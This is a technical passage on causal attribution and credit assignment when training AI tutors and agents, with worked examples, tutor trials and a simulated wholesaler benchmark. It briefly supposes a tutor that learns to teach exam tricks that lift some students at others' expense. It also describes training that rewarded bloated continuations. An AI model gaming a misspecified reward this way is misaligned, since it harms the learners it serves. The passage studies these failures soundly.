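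The damage depends on which outcomes receive the misplaced probability. About half of it went to physically impossible events that counted as hazards, such as a cube that drops below the table but ends up on top of it. When the researchers removed these events and trained again, about 29 points of probability still moved to outcomes that never occurred, but the robot's decisions were only slightly worse on average. The study covers one simulated task and one small model. But the flaw in the objective depends only on the true probabilities, the judge's rule and the choice of comparisons, so a larger model would have the same wrong target. Raising the hazard limit to suit the distorted predictions restored good decisions, but choosing the new limit required the true outcome frequencies, which the comparisons were meant to replace.

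## Whether the output caused the outcome

A world model trained on a school's records learns what tends to follow a hint. If the school gives most of its hints to strong students, good grades will tend to follow hints even if the hints do nothing. Even if the model's predictions are accurate on average, a tutor that uses them to choose between a hint and a full answer could choose badly.

### What would have happened otherwise

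Causal attribution means finding out whether, and by how much, the output changed the outcome. The standard definition compares two outcomes for the same person. Let Y_i(hint) be the exam score that student i would get after a hint, and Y_i(answer) the score the same student would get after the full answer. Statisticians call these potential outcomes, and the effect of giving the hint instead of the answer is

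$$\tau_i = Y_i(\text{hint}) - Y_i(\text{answer})$$

If a student would score 68 after the hint and 61 after the answer, the effect of giving the hint instead of the answer is 7 points. If she would score 68 either way, the effect is zero. The definition requires specifying what the tutor would have done instead, because a hint may help a student more than a full answer but less than a worked example.

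Nobody can observe both scores, because a student can't sit the same exam once after reading the hint and once after reading the answer. Developers can therefore estimate only the average effect, E[Y(hint)] − E[Y(answer)], using different students for each term. GRPO avoids this problem on checkable tasks by sampling several replies to one prompt and scoring them all.

### A gap of 16 points and an effect of 4

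Suppose a school has 2,000 students, and the weaker ones mostly get full answers while the stronger ones mostly get hints.

| | Full answer | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 weaker students | 800 students, average score 50 | 200 students, average score 54 |
| 1,000 stronger students | 200 students, average score 70 | 800 students, average score 74 |
| All 2,000 students | 1,000 students, average score 54 | 1,000 students, average score 70 |

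A hint adds 4 points for weaker and stronger students alike, yet students who got hints scored 16 points higher than students who got full answers. The other 12 points arise because stronger students were more likely to get hints. If the students who got hints had received full answers instead, they would have averaged 66, compared with 54 for the students who did get full answers. This is called confounding, because ability affects both which reply a student gets and how well the student does.

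A reward model trained to predict the exam score from the type of reply alone would predict 70 after a hint and 54 after a full answer. A tutor trained with those predictions as its reward would learn to give hints, which happens to be right, but it would overestimate their benefit by a factor of four. If hints took so much lesson time that they were worth giving only for a gain of at least 10 points, the tutor would give them when it shouldn't. It might also pick up other features of the stronger students' lessons, such as harder vocabulary or fewer worked steps, because those predict high scores too.

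The estimated effect can also have the wrong sign. Suppose hints lower every student's score by 4 points, so that weaker students average 46 with hints and stronger students average 66. Students who got hints would still average 62, 8 points above those who didn't, and the tutor would learn to give hints that harm everyone.

Real data have the same problem. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, an AI math tutor that an Arizona school district offered to 6,000 students. Students who solved at least two problems a week with it scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the year-end test than similar students who used it less. But they may have been keener on math, in which case they would have outscored the others even without Goblins.

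### Letting chance choose the reply

Randomization removes the link between the student and the reply. If a coin flip determines who gets a hint, each group contains about as many weak students as strong ones. In the example, students given hints would average 64 and those given answers 60, and the four-point gap would be the effect of giving a hint instead of an answer. Randomization also balances motivation, family income and every other unrecorded factor, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow.

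A language model already does something like this whenever it samples a reply. If the tutor's policy gives a hint with probability 0.3 in response to a certain prompt, the students who send that prompt get hints at random. On-policy training on exam results therefore has no confounding on average, as long as the developer records the whole prompt and gets every student's result. Confounding returns when someone else, such as a teacher, chose the replies in the data, or when the developer pools results across prompts, as in the reward model above.

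Students can still drop out of a trial after they have been randomly assigned. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, a 2026 trial of an AI tutoring platform for school science, 929 students took the first test and 644 took the last. The control group lost 33.2 percent of its students and the tutored group lost 27.7 percent. About one in 13 of the tutored students who finished may therefore be students who would have dropped out if assigned to the control group. Including them would bias the estimate of the tutor's benefit, downwards if they were weak students and upwards if they were strong.

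### Adjusting for what is known

Schools and clinics often won't let a coin decide. A developer who knows which students were weak can instead compare like with like, and average the gaps according to how common each kind of student is:

$$\sum_x P(x)\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{hint}, x] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{answer}, x]\bigr)$$

Here x is the student's earlier ability. The gap is 4 for both the weaker half of the students and the stronger half, so the estimate is 4.

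This works only if x covers everything that influenced both the reply and the score. The Goblins study compared similar students, but a school's records don't include how much a student wants to learn math. Each kind of student must also have received both kinds of reply. If every weak student got the full answer, any estimate of how hints affect weak students is a guess based on the strong ones.

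Adjusting for too many characteristics can also bias the comparison, because some of them are results of the output. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) faced this problem in a trial of an AI tutor used in remedial math sessions. Students leave those sessions once their scores are good enough. If the tutor works, the students it helps most leave first, and an analysis of those who remain would compare the students it helped least with an ordinary control group. They therefore kept students in the analysis after they had left the sessions. Among students still in remedial sessions, those with the tutor had started 0.088 standard deviations behind the controls, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.044 in the full sample. A developer who studies only the users who kept chatting would introduce the same kind of bias.

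### Reweighting old logs

Suppose a developer wants to know how a new policy π would do, but has only the outcomes of an old policy π₀. Some outputs in the log are ones the new policy would give more often, and these should count for more. The usual estimator multiplies each reward by the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid s_i)}\; r_i$$

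Take a new tutor that always gives hints. The old one gave them to weaker students with probability 0.2, so each of those 200 scores gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. Each of the stronger students' 800 scores gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and every full answer gets a weight of 0. The estimate is

$$\frac{200 \times 5 \times 54 + 800 \times 1.25 \times 74}{2000} = 64$$

The same calculation for a tutor that always gives full answers yields 60, so the difference is again 4.

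The estimator requires the true probability with which the old system chose each output. If a teacher sometimes overrode the tutor for students who looked confused, but the log records only the tutor's own probabilities, the weights are wrong. The old policy must also have had some chance of giving every output that the new policy might give.

Even when these conditions hold, large weights make the estimate noisy. The 1,000 hints in the example are about as informative as 640 equally weighted ones. The noise is far worse for whole replies, because a reply's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. If the new policy makes each of 200 tokens 5 percent more likely, the reply gets a weight of about 17,000, and a few such replies can determine the result. PPO, which uses the same ratio, limits the problem by keeping the new policy close to the old one. A developer who wants to evaluate a very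 different policy can sort replies into a few kinds, such as hints and answers, and use the probability of each kind. The developer must then assume that the new policy's hints are as good as the old one's.

### How many students it takes

None of these methods helps if the effect is too small to see. When a trial compares the averages of two groups of n people each, and individual outcomes have a standard deviation of σ, the difference has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect δ, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is none, δ must be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

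$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

| Effect, in standard deviations | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 256 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 |
| 0.02 | 40,000 |
| 0.002 | 4,000,000 |

An effect of 0.02 standard deviations is 0.3 points on an exam where scores have a standard deviation of 15. That is probably more than one hint adds in a term full of lessons. A student who gets a hint with that effect will do better than one who doesn't 50.6 percent of the time. A single exam result therefore contains almost no information about the reply before it.

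Adjusting for an earlier test reduces the numbers needed. If that test correlates 0.8 with the exam, it accounts for 64 percent of the variance, and the 40,000 falls to 14,400. Each student can also take part in many comparisons at once, as long as each choice is randomized separately. A developer with millions of users could get enough results this way, but only for choices that recur, such as whether to give a hint or an answer on the first request for help. The exact sentence a tutor wrote to one student won't recur in the same circumstances, so training can use it only as an example of a more general type of response.

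### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomized trials published in 2026 measured how access to an AI tutor affected students' results. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* reports a trial in Sierra Leone. Oreopoulos and Low ran theirs in Tennessee, and Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied undergraduates at the University of Maryland in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*.

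| Trial | What chance assigned | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 24 of 48 classrooms used Gemini in half their math lessons for eight weeks | +0.26 on a math test |
| Oreopoulos and Low | 28 of 53 school grades used Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, over two years | +0.06 to +0.08 per school year on a math test |
| Liu and colleagues | 15 of 30 instructors gave their classes an AI study assistant for a semester | −0.37 on final grades among sections of the same course, −0.29 overall |

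In Sierra Leone, 1,763 students in 12 schools took part. Teachers set the goals and wrote the opening prompts, students worked with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what it had learned. An outside company wrote and scored the tests. Because classmates share a teacher and tend to do well or badly together, the 95 percent confidence interval, 0.03 to 0.49, is about as wide as one would expect from 300 students assigned individually.

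The trial gives good evidence that this whole way of teaching helped, but it can't show which of Gemini's replies helped. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76.4 percent of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2.1 percent, but the trial didn't randomize which students got which. Google also couldn't match the chats to individual test scores, because students shared devices in pairs and different pairs used the same device. Partway through, the Gemini app switched from version 2.5 Pro to 3.0 Pro, so the result doesn't measure the effect of either model alone.

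A matching record would have been of limited help. Students and Gemini exchanged 113,344 messages. If Gemini wrote half of them, each pair of students received about 130 messages from it. If the gain is spread evenly across those messages, each one contributed 0.002 standard deviations, and detecting an effect that small would take 4 million students in each group.

In Tennessee, students in 18 middle schools used Khan Academy's exercises during their remedial sessions. Khanmigo, an AI tutor that gives hints and asks questions but withholds answers, was available in one click. Control grades had their usual lessons, often with other practice software. Oreopoulos and Low point out that the gains are close to those from Khan Academy without an AI tutor. The trial assigned the exercises and Khanmigo together, so it can't separate their effects.

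Oreopoulos and Low have records that link each message to the exercise the student was doing. The median student messaged Khanmigo on a third of practice days, and in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5 percent of students' messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Students chose when to ask, which makes it hard to train Khanmigo on what followed its replies. Those who ask after a mistake may be more diligent than those who don't, or more confused, and either difference would distort a comparison between the two groups.

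It is harder to believe that the tutor caused the Maryland result. The study covered 2,379 students, and those with access also took part less in online course activities, by 0.90 standard deviations. But Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15 percent of students with access ever used the assistant. If using it had caused the whole performance loss of 0.29 standard deviations, each user would have lost about 1.9 standard deviations on average, enough to move an average student to the bottom 3 percent. About 40 percent of those users had only one session.

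So access must have affected grades in some other way, or the two groups of instructors differed by chance. With only 15 instructors in each group, a few hard graders could make a large difference. Either way, a developer who used these grades as a reward would mostly be penalizing the assistant for the results of students who never read its output. The finding is also weak evidence about tutoring, since only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in the mode that guides students instead of answering them.

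*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* found an effect in the opposite direction in 2026. Instructors designed their own AI tools for their courses, and scores on mostly supervised, handwritten exams rose by 0.32 standard deviations. The term "AI tutor" evidently covers tools with quite different effects, which is a reason to randomize something narrower.

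*StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, to different AI tutors without telling them which they had. This can show which tutor teaches better, but not which of its replies make the difference. The Hechinger Report describes an experiment in which nearly 800 high school students in Taiwan learned Python with the same AI tutor, while the researchers varied which problems it set next. A developer could train directly on the result of this kind of comparison, because a tutor chooses the next problem over and over.

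*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested AI help during math practice. The help made students more likely to get their next attempt right after a mistake. On a delayed test, the most encouraging gains were only marginally significant and mostly concerned material the students had practiced. Effects are easier to detect on outcomes closer to the AI's reply, but the developer may learn less from them about how students will do on the exam.

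### When the user also has a choice

An output often has no effect unless somebody acts on it. Suppose students have a 50 percent chance of passing, and a hint raises it to 70 percent, but only for those who try the problem again. Trying again without a hint has no effect. If 40 percent of students try again, giving everyone a hint raises the pass rate by 0.4 × 20 = 8 percentage points.

Trial reports distinguish the two numbers. The 8 points are the intent-to-treat effect, which is the effect of offering something whether or not people use it. The 20 points are the effect on those who use it. Researchers can calculate this by dividing 8 by 0.4, the share who use it, if the offer has no effect on people who don't. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a trial of a health chatbot for patients, reports both kinds of estimate. In the Maryland trial, the same division gave an implausible loss of 1.9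 standard deviations, which suggests that the offer also affected people who didn't use it.

For training, the 8 points are usually the right reward, because the tutor chooses the hint and the student chooses whether to use it. To score well on this measure, the tutor has to write hints that students try. If the developer instead compares only the students who tried again with everyone who got a full answer, motivation confounds the comparison once more.

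Potential outcomes can't be used to divide credit for the 20-point gain between the hint and the student's effort. The whole gain disappears without the hint, and it also disappears without the effort, so each has an effect of 20 points and the two effects add up to 40. A developer can still use the definition to work out what would change if the tutor acted differently.

Personal advice depends even more on the user's choice. In a 2025 trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people talked with an AI system for 20 minutes about matters such as health, careers and relationships. *Tailored to you* (2026) recounts that many then reported following its advice, but Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that their well-being didn't improve. A developer who counted followed advice as success would have judged the system much more favorably than one who measured well-being.

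A model would learn little about a particular piece of advice from either measure. A chatbot might advise one person to phone her sister and another to leave his job, and if one is helped and the other harmed, the effects can cancel out in an average. Following advice is also weak evidence that the advice changed anything. Someone who has already decided to resign, and whose chatbot agrees, will truthfully report that they followed its advice, even though the outcome would have been the same without the conversation.

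People's decisions about their own money are a stricter test than their self-reports. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, and the winner's decision was binding. They preferred the AI's advice to a person's, but neither changed their behavior. Rewarding the model for a generous donation that followed one of these conversations would therefore have been a mistake.

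Advisers can influence whether people act. *Tailored to you* cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. A developer could randomize the advice and its justification separately in a trial to learn whether to improve what the model recommends or how it explains its recommendations.

### Effects that spread to other people

So far, each student's score has depended only on the reply that student received, but this is often false in a classroom. A student who comes to understand factoring may explain it to a friend who got the full answer, raising the friend's score too. Comparing their scores would miss at least part of the benefit of the first student's reply, and possibly all of it.

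*Helping the Many by Tutoring the Few* (Bingley, Dietrichson and colleagues, 2026) measured how much human tutoring helps classmates who aren't tutored. The researchers randomized 81 Danish schools with 2,583 kindergartners. In the treatment schools, staff tutored about one child in six in early reading, and the researchers tested every child. Reading scores rose by 0.27 standard deviations across all children, and those without a tutor gained at least 0.19.

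Suppose the tutored children gained 0.70 and their classmates 0.19, which fits the school-wide average. An ordinary trial comparing children within a school would measure an effect of 0.51 on one child in six, or about 0.08 per child in the school. The true gain per child was more than three times as large. Bingley and colleagues suspect that the staff who did the tutoring also began to teach whole classes differently, since even the best readers improved. An AI tutor might not have that effect on teachers, so the multiplier may not be the same size for AI tutoring.

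Researchers can handle such spillovers by randomizing whole classes or schools, as long as little spreads between them. This makes the estimate less precise, because 40,000 students in a few hundred schools provide far less information than 40,000 independent students. The trial in Sierra Leone randomized classrooms, and many of its teachers taught both Gemini and control classes. Google argues that any spillover would have made the measured effect too small. That is true if good ideas spread to the control classes, but not if teachers focused on preparing the Gemini lessons and neglected the others. The school monitors recorded only two incidents of spillover, both involving a control student who sat in on a Gemini lesson, but that kind of neglect would be hard for them to see.

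*Directional AI Advice* tested for spillover through doctors, who might treat other patients differently after seeing some who arrived better prepared. The trial found no such change for patients without the chatbot, but that may depend on how few of a doctor's patients had it.

Spillovers can also make a worthless output look useful. If an exam board always passes the top 60 percent of students, a tutor that teaches exam tricks to half the students will raise their pass rate and lower the other half's by the same amount. A trial that randomized individual students would show a clear benefit, and a tutor trained on those results would learn to teach the tricks. Once every student had the tutor, 60 percent would still pass.

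## Which decision deserves the credit

A trial can show that a term of AI tutoring raised exam results without showing which of the tutor's messages were responsible. Credit assignment is the problem of dividing responsibility for an outcome among the many decisions that preceded it. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described it in 1961. He asked whether, if winning a game of chess takes a million decisions, each could get a millionth of the credit. That works only if the decisions are largely independent of one another. As a warning, Minsky described a learner that wrote programs of 64 instructions and, whenever a program worked, made each of its instructions more likely to appear again. It took about a thousand times longer to solve simple problems than random guessing would have.

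GRPO also gives every token in a reply the same advantage, so good and bad decisions are treated alike. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on this problem and shows how much the number of decisions has grown. A model solves an easy school math problem in about 500 tokens. DeepSeek's R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on hard competition problems, and coding agents in one setup averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If one bad tool call on turn 3 causes such an agent to fail, dozens of sensible later actions get the same penalty as the mistake.

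Suppose a tutor makes 100 decisions in a term, and each independently raises or lowers the student's exam score by one point. Scores then have a standard deviation of 10, and a good decision leaves the score two points higher than a bad one would. Detecting the effect of one decision takes about 400 students in each group, by the sample-size formula in the last section. With 400 decisions, the standard deviation is 20 and each group needs about 1,600 students. The credit a decision wrongly gets for the effects of other decisions averages out over enough students, but the number needed grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

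### Recent decisions and predicted progress

The oldest remedy is discounting, which gives a lesson the day before the exam more credit than one three months earlier. This reduces noise, because early decisions get less credit or blame for later luck. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) objected in *Hindsight Credit Assignment* that discounting uses time as a stand-in for relevance. If the student learned factoring in the first week and only reviewed it on the last day, discounting gives most of the credit to the review.

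A learned value estimate instead predicts the final return from each point along the way. Each decision's credit is the change in the prediction, plus any reward received at that step:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the tutor's student starts with a 50 percent chance of passing and eventually passes. With γ at 1, the credit looks like this:

| Event | Predicted chance of passing afterwards | Credit from the change | Credit from the result alone |
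|---|---|---|---|
| Hint about factoring | 0.62 | +0.12 | +0.50 |
| Long digression | 0.60 | −0.02 | +0.50 |
| Worked example | 0.60 | 0 | +0.50 |
| Student passes the exam | 1 | +0.40 | |

The last column compares the pass with the 50 percent the developer expected at the start, and the digression gets as much credit as the hint. In the middle column, no decision gets credit for the remaining 0.40, because it reflects luck in the exam and anything the predictions did not account for.

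PPO usually blends the two approaches:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

With λ at 0, this gives the middle column. With λ at 1, each decision's credit is the final result minus the prediction made just before it, which is 0.50 for the hint and 0.38 for the digression. Raising λ makes the credit depend less on the predictions and more on luck.

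Good predictions are hard to learn when the reward comes late. Suppose a learner starts with every lesson's value at 0 and moves each one a tenth of the way toward the value that follows it. The first student who passes raises the value of the last lesson to 0.1. The second raises the value of the lesson before it to 0.01, and the third raises the one before that to 0.001. With 90 lessons, the value of the first doesn't change until the 90th student passes, and then it rises by 10⁻⁹⁰.

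### Paying out the final reward early

In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved that the number of updates this kind of learning needs can grow exponentially with the delay. Their method trains a network on finished episodes to predict the final return from the sequence of events so far. It then gives each step the change in that prediction as an immediate reward. These rewards add up to the original return, so poor predictions only slow learning and don't change which policy is best.

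The paper's example is a watch repairer deciding whether a certain brand is worth repairing. The delivery cost comes later and depends partly on the weather, so it takes many sales before the average profit shows whether the brand is worth it. A network that has learned how much bad weather adds to the cost can attribute that part to the weather, which makes it clear much sooner whether the brand is profitable. In the 2018 experiments, the method was far faster than competing methods on artificial tasks with delayed rewards. It also improved PPO's scores on Atari games, most clearly in those where rewards came late.

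Credit can still go to the wrong step. If a mock exam the week before the real one predicts the grade almost perfectly, the network may learn to rely only on the mock exam and give no credit to the lessons that produced both results. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this explaining away. A network trained on a school's records would also reproduce any confounding in them.

### Working backwards from the outcome

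Harutyunyan and colleagues reversed the usual question. Instead of predicting what an action will lead to, their method starts from the return Z that followed and estimates how likely it is that the agent had taken action a. If h is that probability and π is the policy's ordinary probability of the action, the advantage is

$$A(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(1 - \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{h(a \mid s, Z)}\right) Z\right]$$

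where the average is over episodes in which the agent took a. When the return gives no clue to the action, h equals π and the action gets no credit.

Suppose the tutor gives hints and full answers equally often, and 60 percent of students pass after a hint and 55 percent after an answer. Of the students who pass, 52.2 percent had a hint. Each pass after a hint therefore gets a credit of 1 − 0.5/0.522, or about 0.042, and each failure after a hint gets 0. The average credit for a hint is 0.025, which is correct because the pass rate after a hint is 2.5 percentage points above the overall rate of 57.5 percent. Subtracting the overall pass rate as a baseline gives the same average, but the individual scores are +0.425 for a pass and −0.575 for a failure, which vary about 24 times as much as the hindsight credits.

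The method requires knowing h, and learning h still takes data. Distinguishing 52.2 percent from 50 takes about 2,100 passing students. The method helps when a model can learn h from many similar situations and apply it to a new one. For language models, h is especially hard to learn because the possible actions include every text the model could write. *GraphHCA* (2026), a recent version for agents on long tasks, estimates a single number for each state instead of a probability for each text.

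### Restarting from the same point

A developer who can restart a model from earlier points in a task can measure a decision's value by comparing attempts that start before and after it. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) does this for math problems. It cuts off a model's solution after each step, has the model finish it nine times from there, and uses the share of correct answers as the value of that point. If three of nine attempts succeed when started before a step and eight of nine succeed when started after it, the step's advantage is 8/9 − 3/9, or 0.56.

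Nine attempts give a rough estimate, with a standard error of up to 17 percentage points, but the errors average out during training. Most steps made little or no difference to the chance of success. The researchers also used 256 attempts per point to check PPO's value network. The network looked well trained by the usual measure of fit, but for most of training it did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. This may be why GRPO loses so little by dropping the value network.

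With a small model, each round of VinePPO took up to five times as long as a round of PPO, but VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time. With a larger model, each round took up to twice as long, and VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in two thirds of the time.

Restarting a math solution partway through is easy because nearly everything that matters is in the text. A coding agent also changes files and starts programs. *SPROUT* (2026) therefore saves the agent's files and conversation after every turn, and forbids background processes so that each save is complete. Each new branch gets its own copy of the files. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, restore a few chosen moments, try a different action at each and continue to the end. They use the difference between the original final return and the new one as the advantage of the original action.

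One such comparison is very noisy, and Li and colleagues list chance and the cost of restoring states among the method's limitations.

Zhang proves that comparisons from a restored state give an unbiased estimate of an action's effect if both branches start from the same complete state and continue under the same rules. If a text log leaves out a confounder, the same data can fit equally well whether the action helped or harmed. Even with a restored state, the effect depends on who continues afterwards. For example, a hint that prepares the student for factoring helps little if the tutor then explains factoring badly.

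Researchers can reset a simulated business to any earlier morning, which they can't do with a student in a real school. This lets them study decisions whose effects take weeks to appear.

### A simulated wholesaler

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) introduces SMB Bench, in which a language model buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler over 90 days. The wholesaler sells 18 to 20 perishable products to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers, called accounts. The model starts a new conversation each morning, so it remembers only what it wrote in its notebook. It can query the business's records, compare suppliers, place orders and update its notes before the day runs.

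The model's choices have three delayed effects. When a shelf is empty, the sales records don't show what shoppers would have bought, so demand looks lower than it is. When an account receives less than it ordered, it orders less in the following weeks. If deliveries are 10 percent short for three weeks, the wholesaler eventually loses two thirds of that account's business. The model can protect accounts by having the wholesaler fill any shortfall from a local market at 6 a.m., but this costs about 2.5 times the wholesale price and uses up cash needed for later stock.

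Each of six businesses runs under three conditions. Accounts don't react to short deliveries in the normal condition, but they do in the customer-loss and supplier-shock conditions. In the supplier-shock condition, the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from day 21. On the first morning, the model sees the same information in all three conditions. If a model protects its accounts more over time in the customer-loss condition than in the normal one, the difference is evidence that it responded to the losses.

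The final score is the change in the business's value, including a deduction for customers who have reduced their orders. Bansal and colleagues ran 16 of the most capable current models and scored 859 of the 90-day quarters. They compared the models with three programs that contain no language model.

| Buyer | Average profit per quarter |
|---|---|
| Solver that knows the future | $16,923 |
| Scripted expert | $10,795 |
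| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 |
| GPT-6 Luna, the lowest-scoring model | −$8,667 |

Only the three models in the table beat the fixed buying rule. The rule estimates demand from the past 14 days, corrects for empty shelves, buys from the cheapest supplier and keeps a small buffer. It takes no notes and never changes, even after customers start to leave.

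### Noticing, attributing and acting

The notebooks the models kept help explain why the models did so badly. Bansal and colleagues examined nine of the models in detail and found 136 cases in which a model wrote down a demand forecast for a product. In 107 of them, the model stocked less than 60 percent of its forecast. GPT-6 Astra recorded that broccoli had been out of stock for seven days in a row, but it kept ordering too little and ran out on nine of the next ten days.

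The researchers used the simulator to check whether the low orders were a sensible precaution against waste. They took 50 cases in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had written in its notes that it should restock, reset the simulator to that morning and placed the order. The models had raised their orders in only eight of these cases. Following the notes increased the value of the business by 1.3 to 2.7 percent of sales.

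Customer losses are harder to diagnose, because the model has to connect a fall in orders with its own deliveries weeks earlier. The nine models completed 323 quarters in which accounts reacted to short deliveries. The model wrote down the connection in 69 of these quarters (21.4 percent). It also protected all six accounts within three mornings of writing it in 12 (3.7 percent). Grok 4.7 made the connection in 26 quarters but never acted in time. In one quarter, Claude Opus 5.5 noticed on day 33 that orders were falling, blamed outside demand, and did not turn on protection until day 71.

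Noticing that orders have fallen, attributing the fall to short deliveries, and acting on that explanation are therefore separate achievements. The two percentages do make the models look somewhat worse than they were, because some buyers had few losses to explain and little left to change. By day 14, Gemini 4 Argon was protecting every account in the customer-loss quarters, and GPT-6 Astra was protecting 93.5 percent of the products sold to accounts.

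Claude Fable 5.1 raised its level of protection by 13 percentage points between day 14 and day 88 of the customer-loss quarters. It raised protection by 26 points in the normal quarters, the comparison condition, where there were no losses to learn from, so the 13-point increase is not good evidence that it learned from experience. Across the nine models, the average difference between the two conditions was 1.5 points, and no model showed a statistically clear response.

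Grok 4.7 reached the same conclusion in both versions of one business: "No evidence from the eight-day history shows that shortfalls reduce future orders." This did no harm in the normal version, but in the other, orders from its unprotected accounts fell to between 11 and 20 percent of their usual level. Gemini 4 Argon did much better in one quarter, when it in effect ran a small controlled experiment. It protected two accounts on day 2. By day 10 it saw that orders from the other four had roughly halved while orders from the first two held steady, and it protected the other four that morning.

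*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) found a similar gap between diagnosis and action in a 26-week simulation of an electronics importer. Four models correctly named 84 to 88 percent of hidden problems, such as port congestion, usually within a week. These rates are much higher than in SMB Bench, but the task was easier. The prompt described the possible problems, the model had to write an explanation with every order, and the model's own actions never caused the problems.

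Deb and Krishnan scored each model on a scale where 0 is a simple rule that ignores the warning signs and 1 is a statistical planner that sees only what the model sees. Scores ranged from −0.23 to 0.62. Two of the four models did worse than the simple rule, although they identified problems slightly faster than the other two. They also ran out of stock least often after a correct diagnosis, so they seem to have scored poorly because they overreacted and spent more on protection than it was worth.

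The gap also appears outside business. *Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026) tested models on the care of patients over time and found them much better at recognizing relevant evidence than at choosing the next action. Models' ranks on the two tasks were only weakly correlated (0.37).

### Four continuations from one morning

Bansal and colleagues then tried to train a smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B, to do better. In earlier attempts they had rewarded single decisions, such as how many onions to order. Scores on those decisions rose while profit over 90 days fell. Crediting decisions separately works when they are independent, but these products share delivery trucks, storage and cash, so a good onion order can be bad for the business.

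Copying successful buyers didn't work either. The researchers trained a related model, Qwen3.6-35B, on 65,235 actions from the 44 most profitable quarters on the training businesses. When this model took over from day 60, it broke down in 17 of 24 attempts, mostly because it wrote badly formatted commands, and it never beat the original buyer. The records contained the frontier models' actions but not their private reasoning, which may be why imitation failed.

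The method they settled on works as follows:

1. Pick a quarter that a frontier model has already played, and a morning between day 60 and day 85.
2. Replay the quarter up to that morning, so that stock, cash, customers and notes are exactly as they were.
3. Let Qwen continue to day 89 four times, with the same future chance events each time.
4. Give a continuation a reward of 1 if it finishes without a breakdown and earns more than the original buyer did, and 0 otherwise.
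5. Convert the four rewards into advantages and update the model.

All four continuations share the same first 60 to 85 days, so whatever happened then can't affect the comparison. If R̄ is the average of the four rewards, the advantage of continuation i is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\bar{R}}$$

When one of the four beats the original buyer, the average reward R̄ is 0.25. The winner gets (1 − 0.25)/0.25 = +3, and each of the others gets (0 − 0.25)/0.25 = −1. GRPO divides by the standard deviation instead of the average.

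| Continuations that win | Winner and loser, this method | Winner and loser, GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | +3 and −1 | +1.73 and −0.58 |
| 2 of 4 | +1 and −1 | +1 and −1 |
| 3 of 4 | +0.33 and −1 | +0.58 and −1.73 |
| None or all | 0 | 0 |

Dividing by the average gives more weight to mornings when success is rare. The whole training run consisted of 16 groups of four continuations. In 8 of those groups, all four won or all four lost, so those groups had no effect.

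In one group, Claude Opus 5.5 was the original buyer and had lost $3,953 by the end of the quarter. Qwen took over on day 66 in four continuations. One lost only $3,693 and got +3, while the other three got −1. The winner was the only one to turn on protection for all accounts, on day 82. But the +3 applied to everything it had written over 24 mornings, including orders unrelated to protection. The method removes the noise from the shared past, but it doesn't divide credit among the decisions within each continuation.

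### When a breakdown costs $65,000

With a reward of 0 or 1, a continuation that misses the target by $94 scores the same as one that misses it by thousands. Bansal and colleagues also tried using profit in dollars as the reward, with each continuation's advantage equal to its profit minus the average profit of the other three. A continuation that broke down counted as a loss of $65,000.

Suppose three continuations lose $19,000, $20,000 and $21,000, and a fourth breaks down. In thousands of dollars, the advantages are:

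| Continuation | Profit | Advantage | Advantage without the breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −19 | +16.3 | +1.5 |
| B | −20 | +15.0 | 0 |
| C | −21 | +13.7 | −1.5 |
| D (breaks down) | −65 | −45.0 | |

Continuation C is the worst of the three that finished, yet training would strongly encourage it. The $2,000 difference between A and C, which the developer wants the model to learn from, has little effect compared with the penalty. Under the other scheme, if the original buyer had lost $17,000, all four continuations would score 0 and the model would not change.

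This is close to what happened. In groups with a breakdown, the continuations that finished, including some that trailed the original buyer by more than $3,000, had an average advantage of +15.3. Many of them were long-winded and had nearly reached the length limit that causes breakdowns. Over the first four updates, the share of continuations that finished fell from 100 to 69 percent, compared with 94 percent for the scheme with 0 and 1. By the sixth update it was 50 percent, and the model was writing two and a half times as much per call as at the start.

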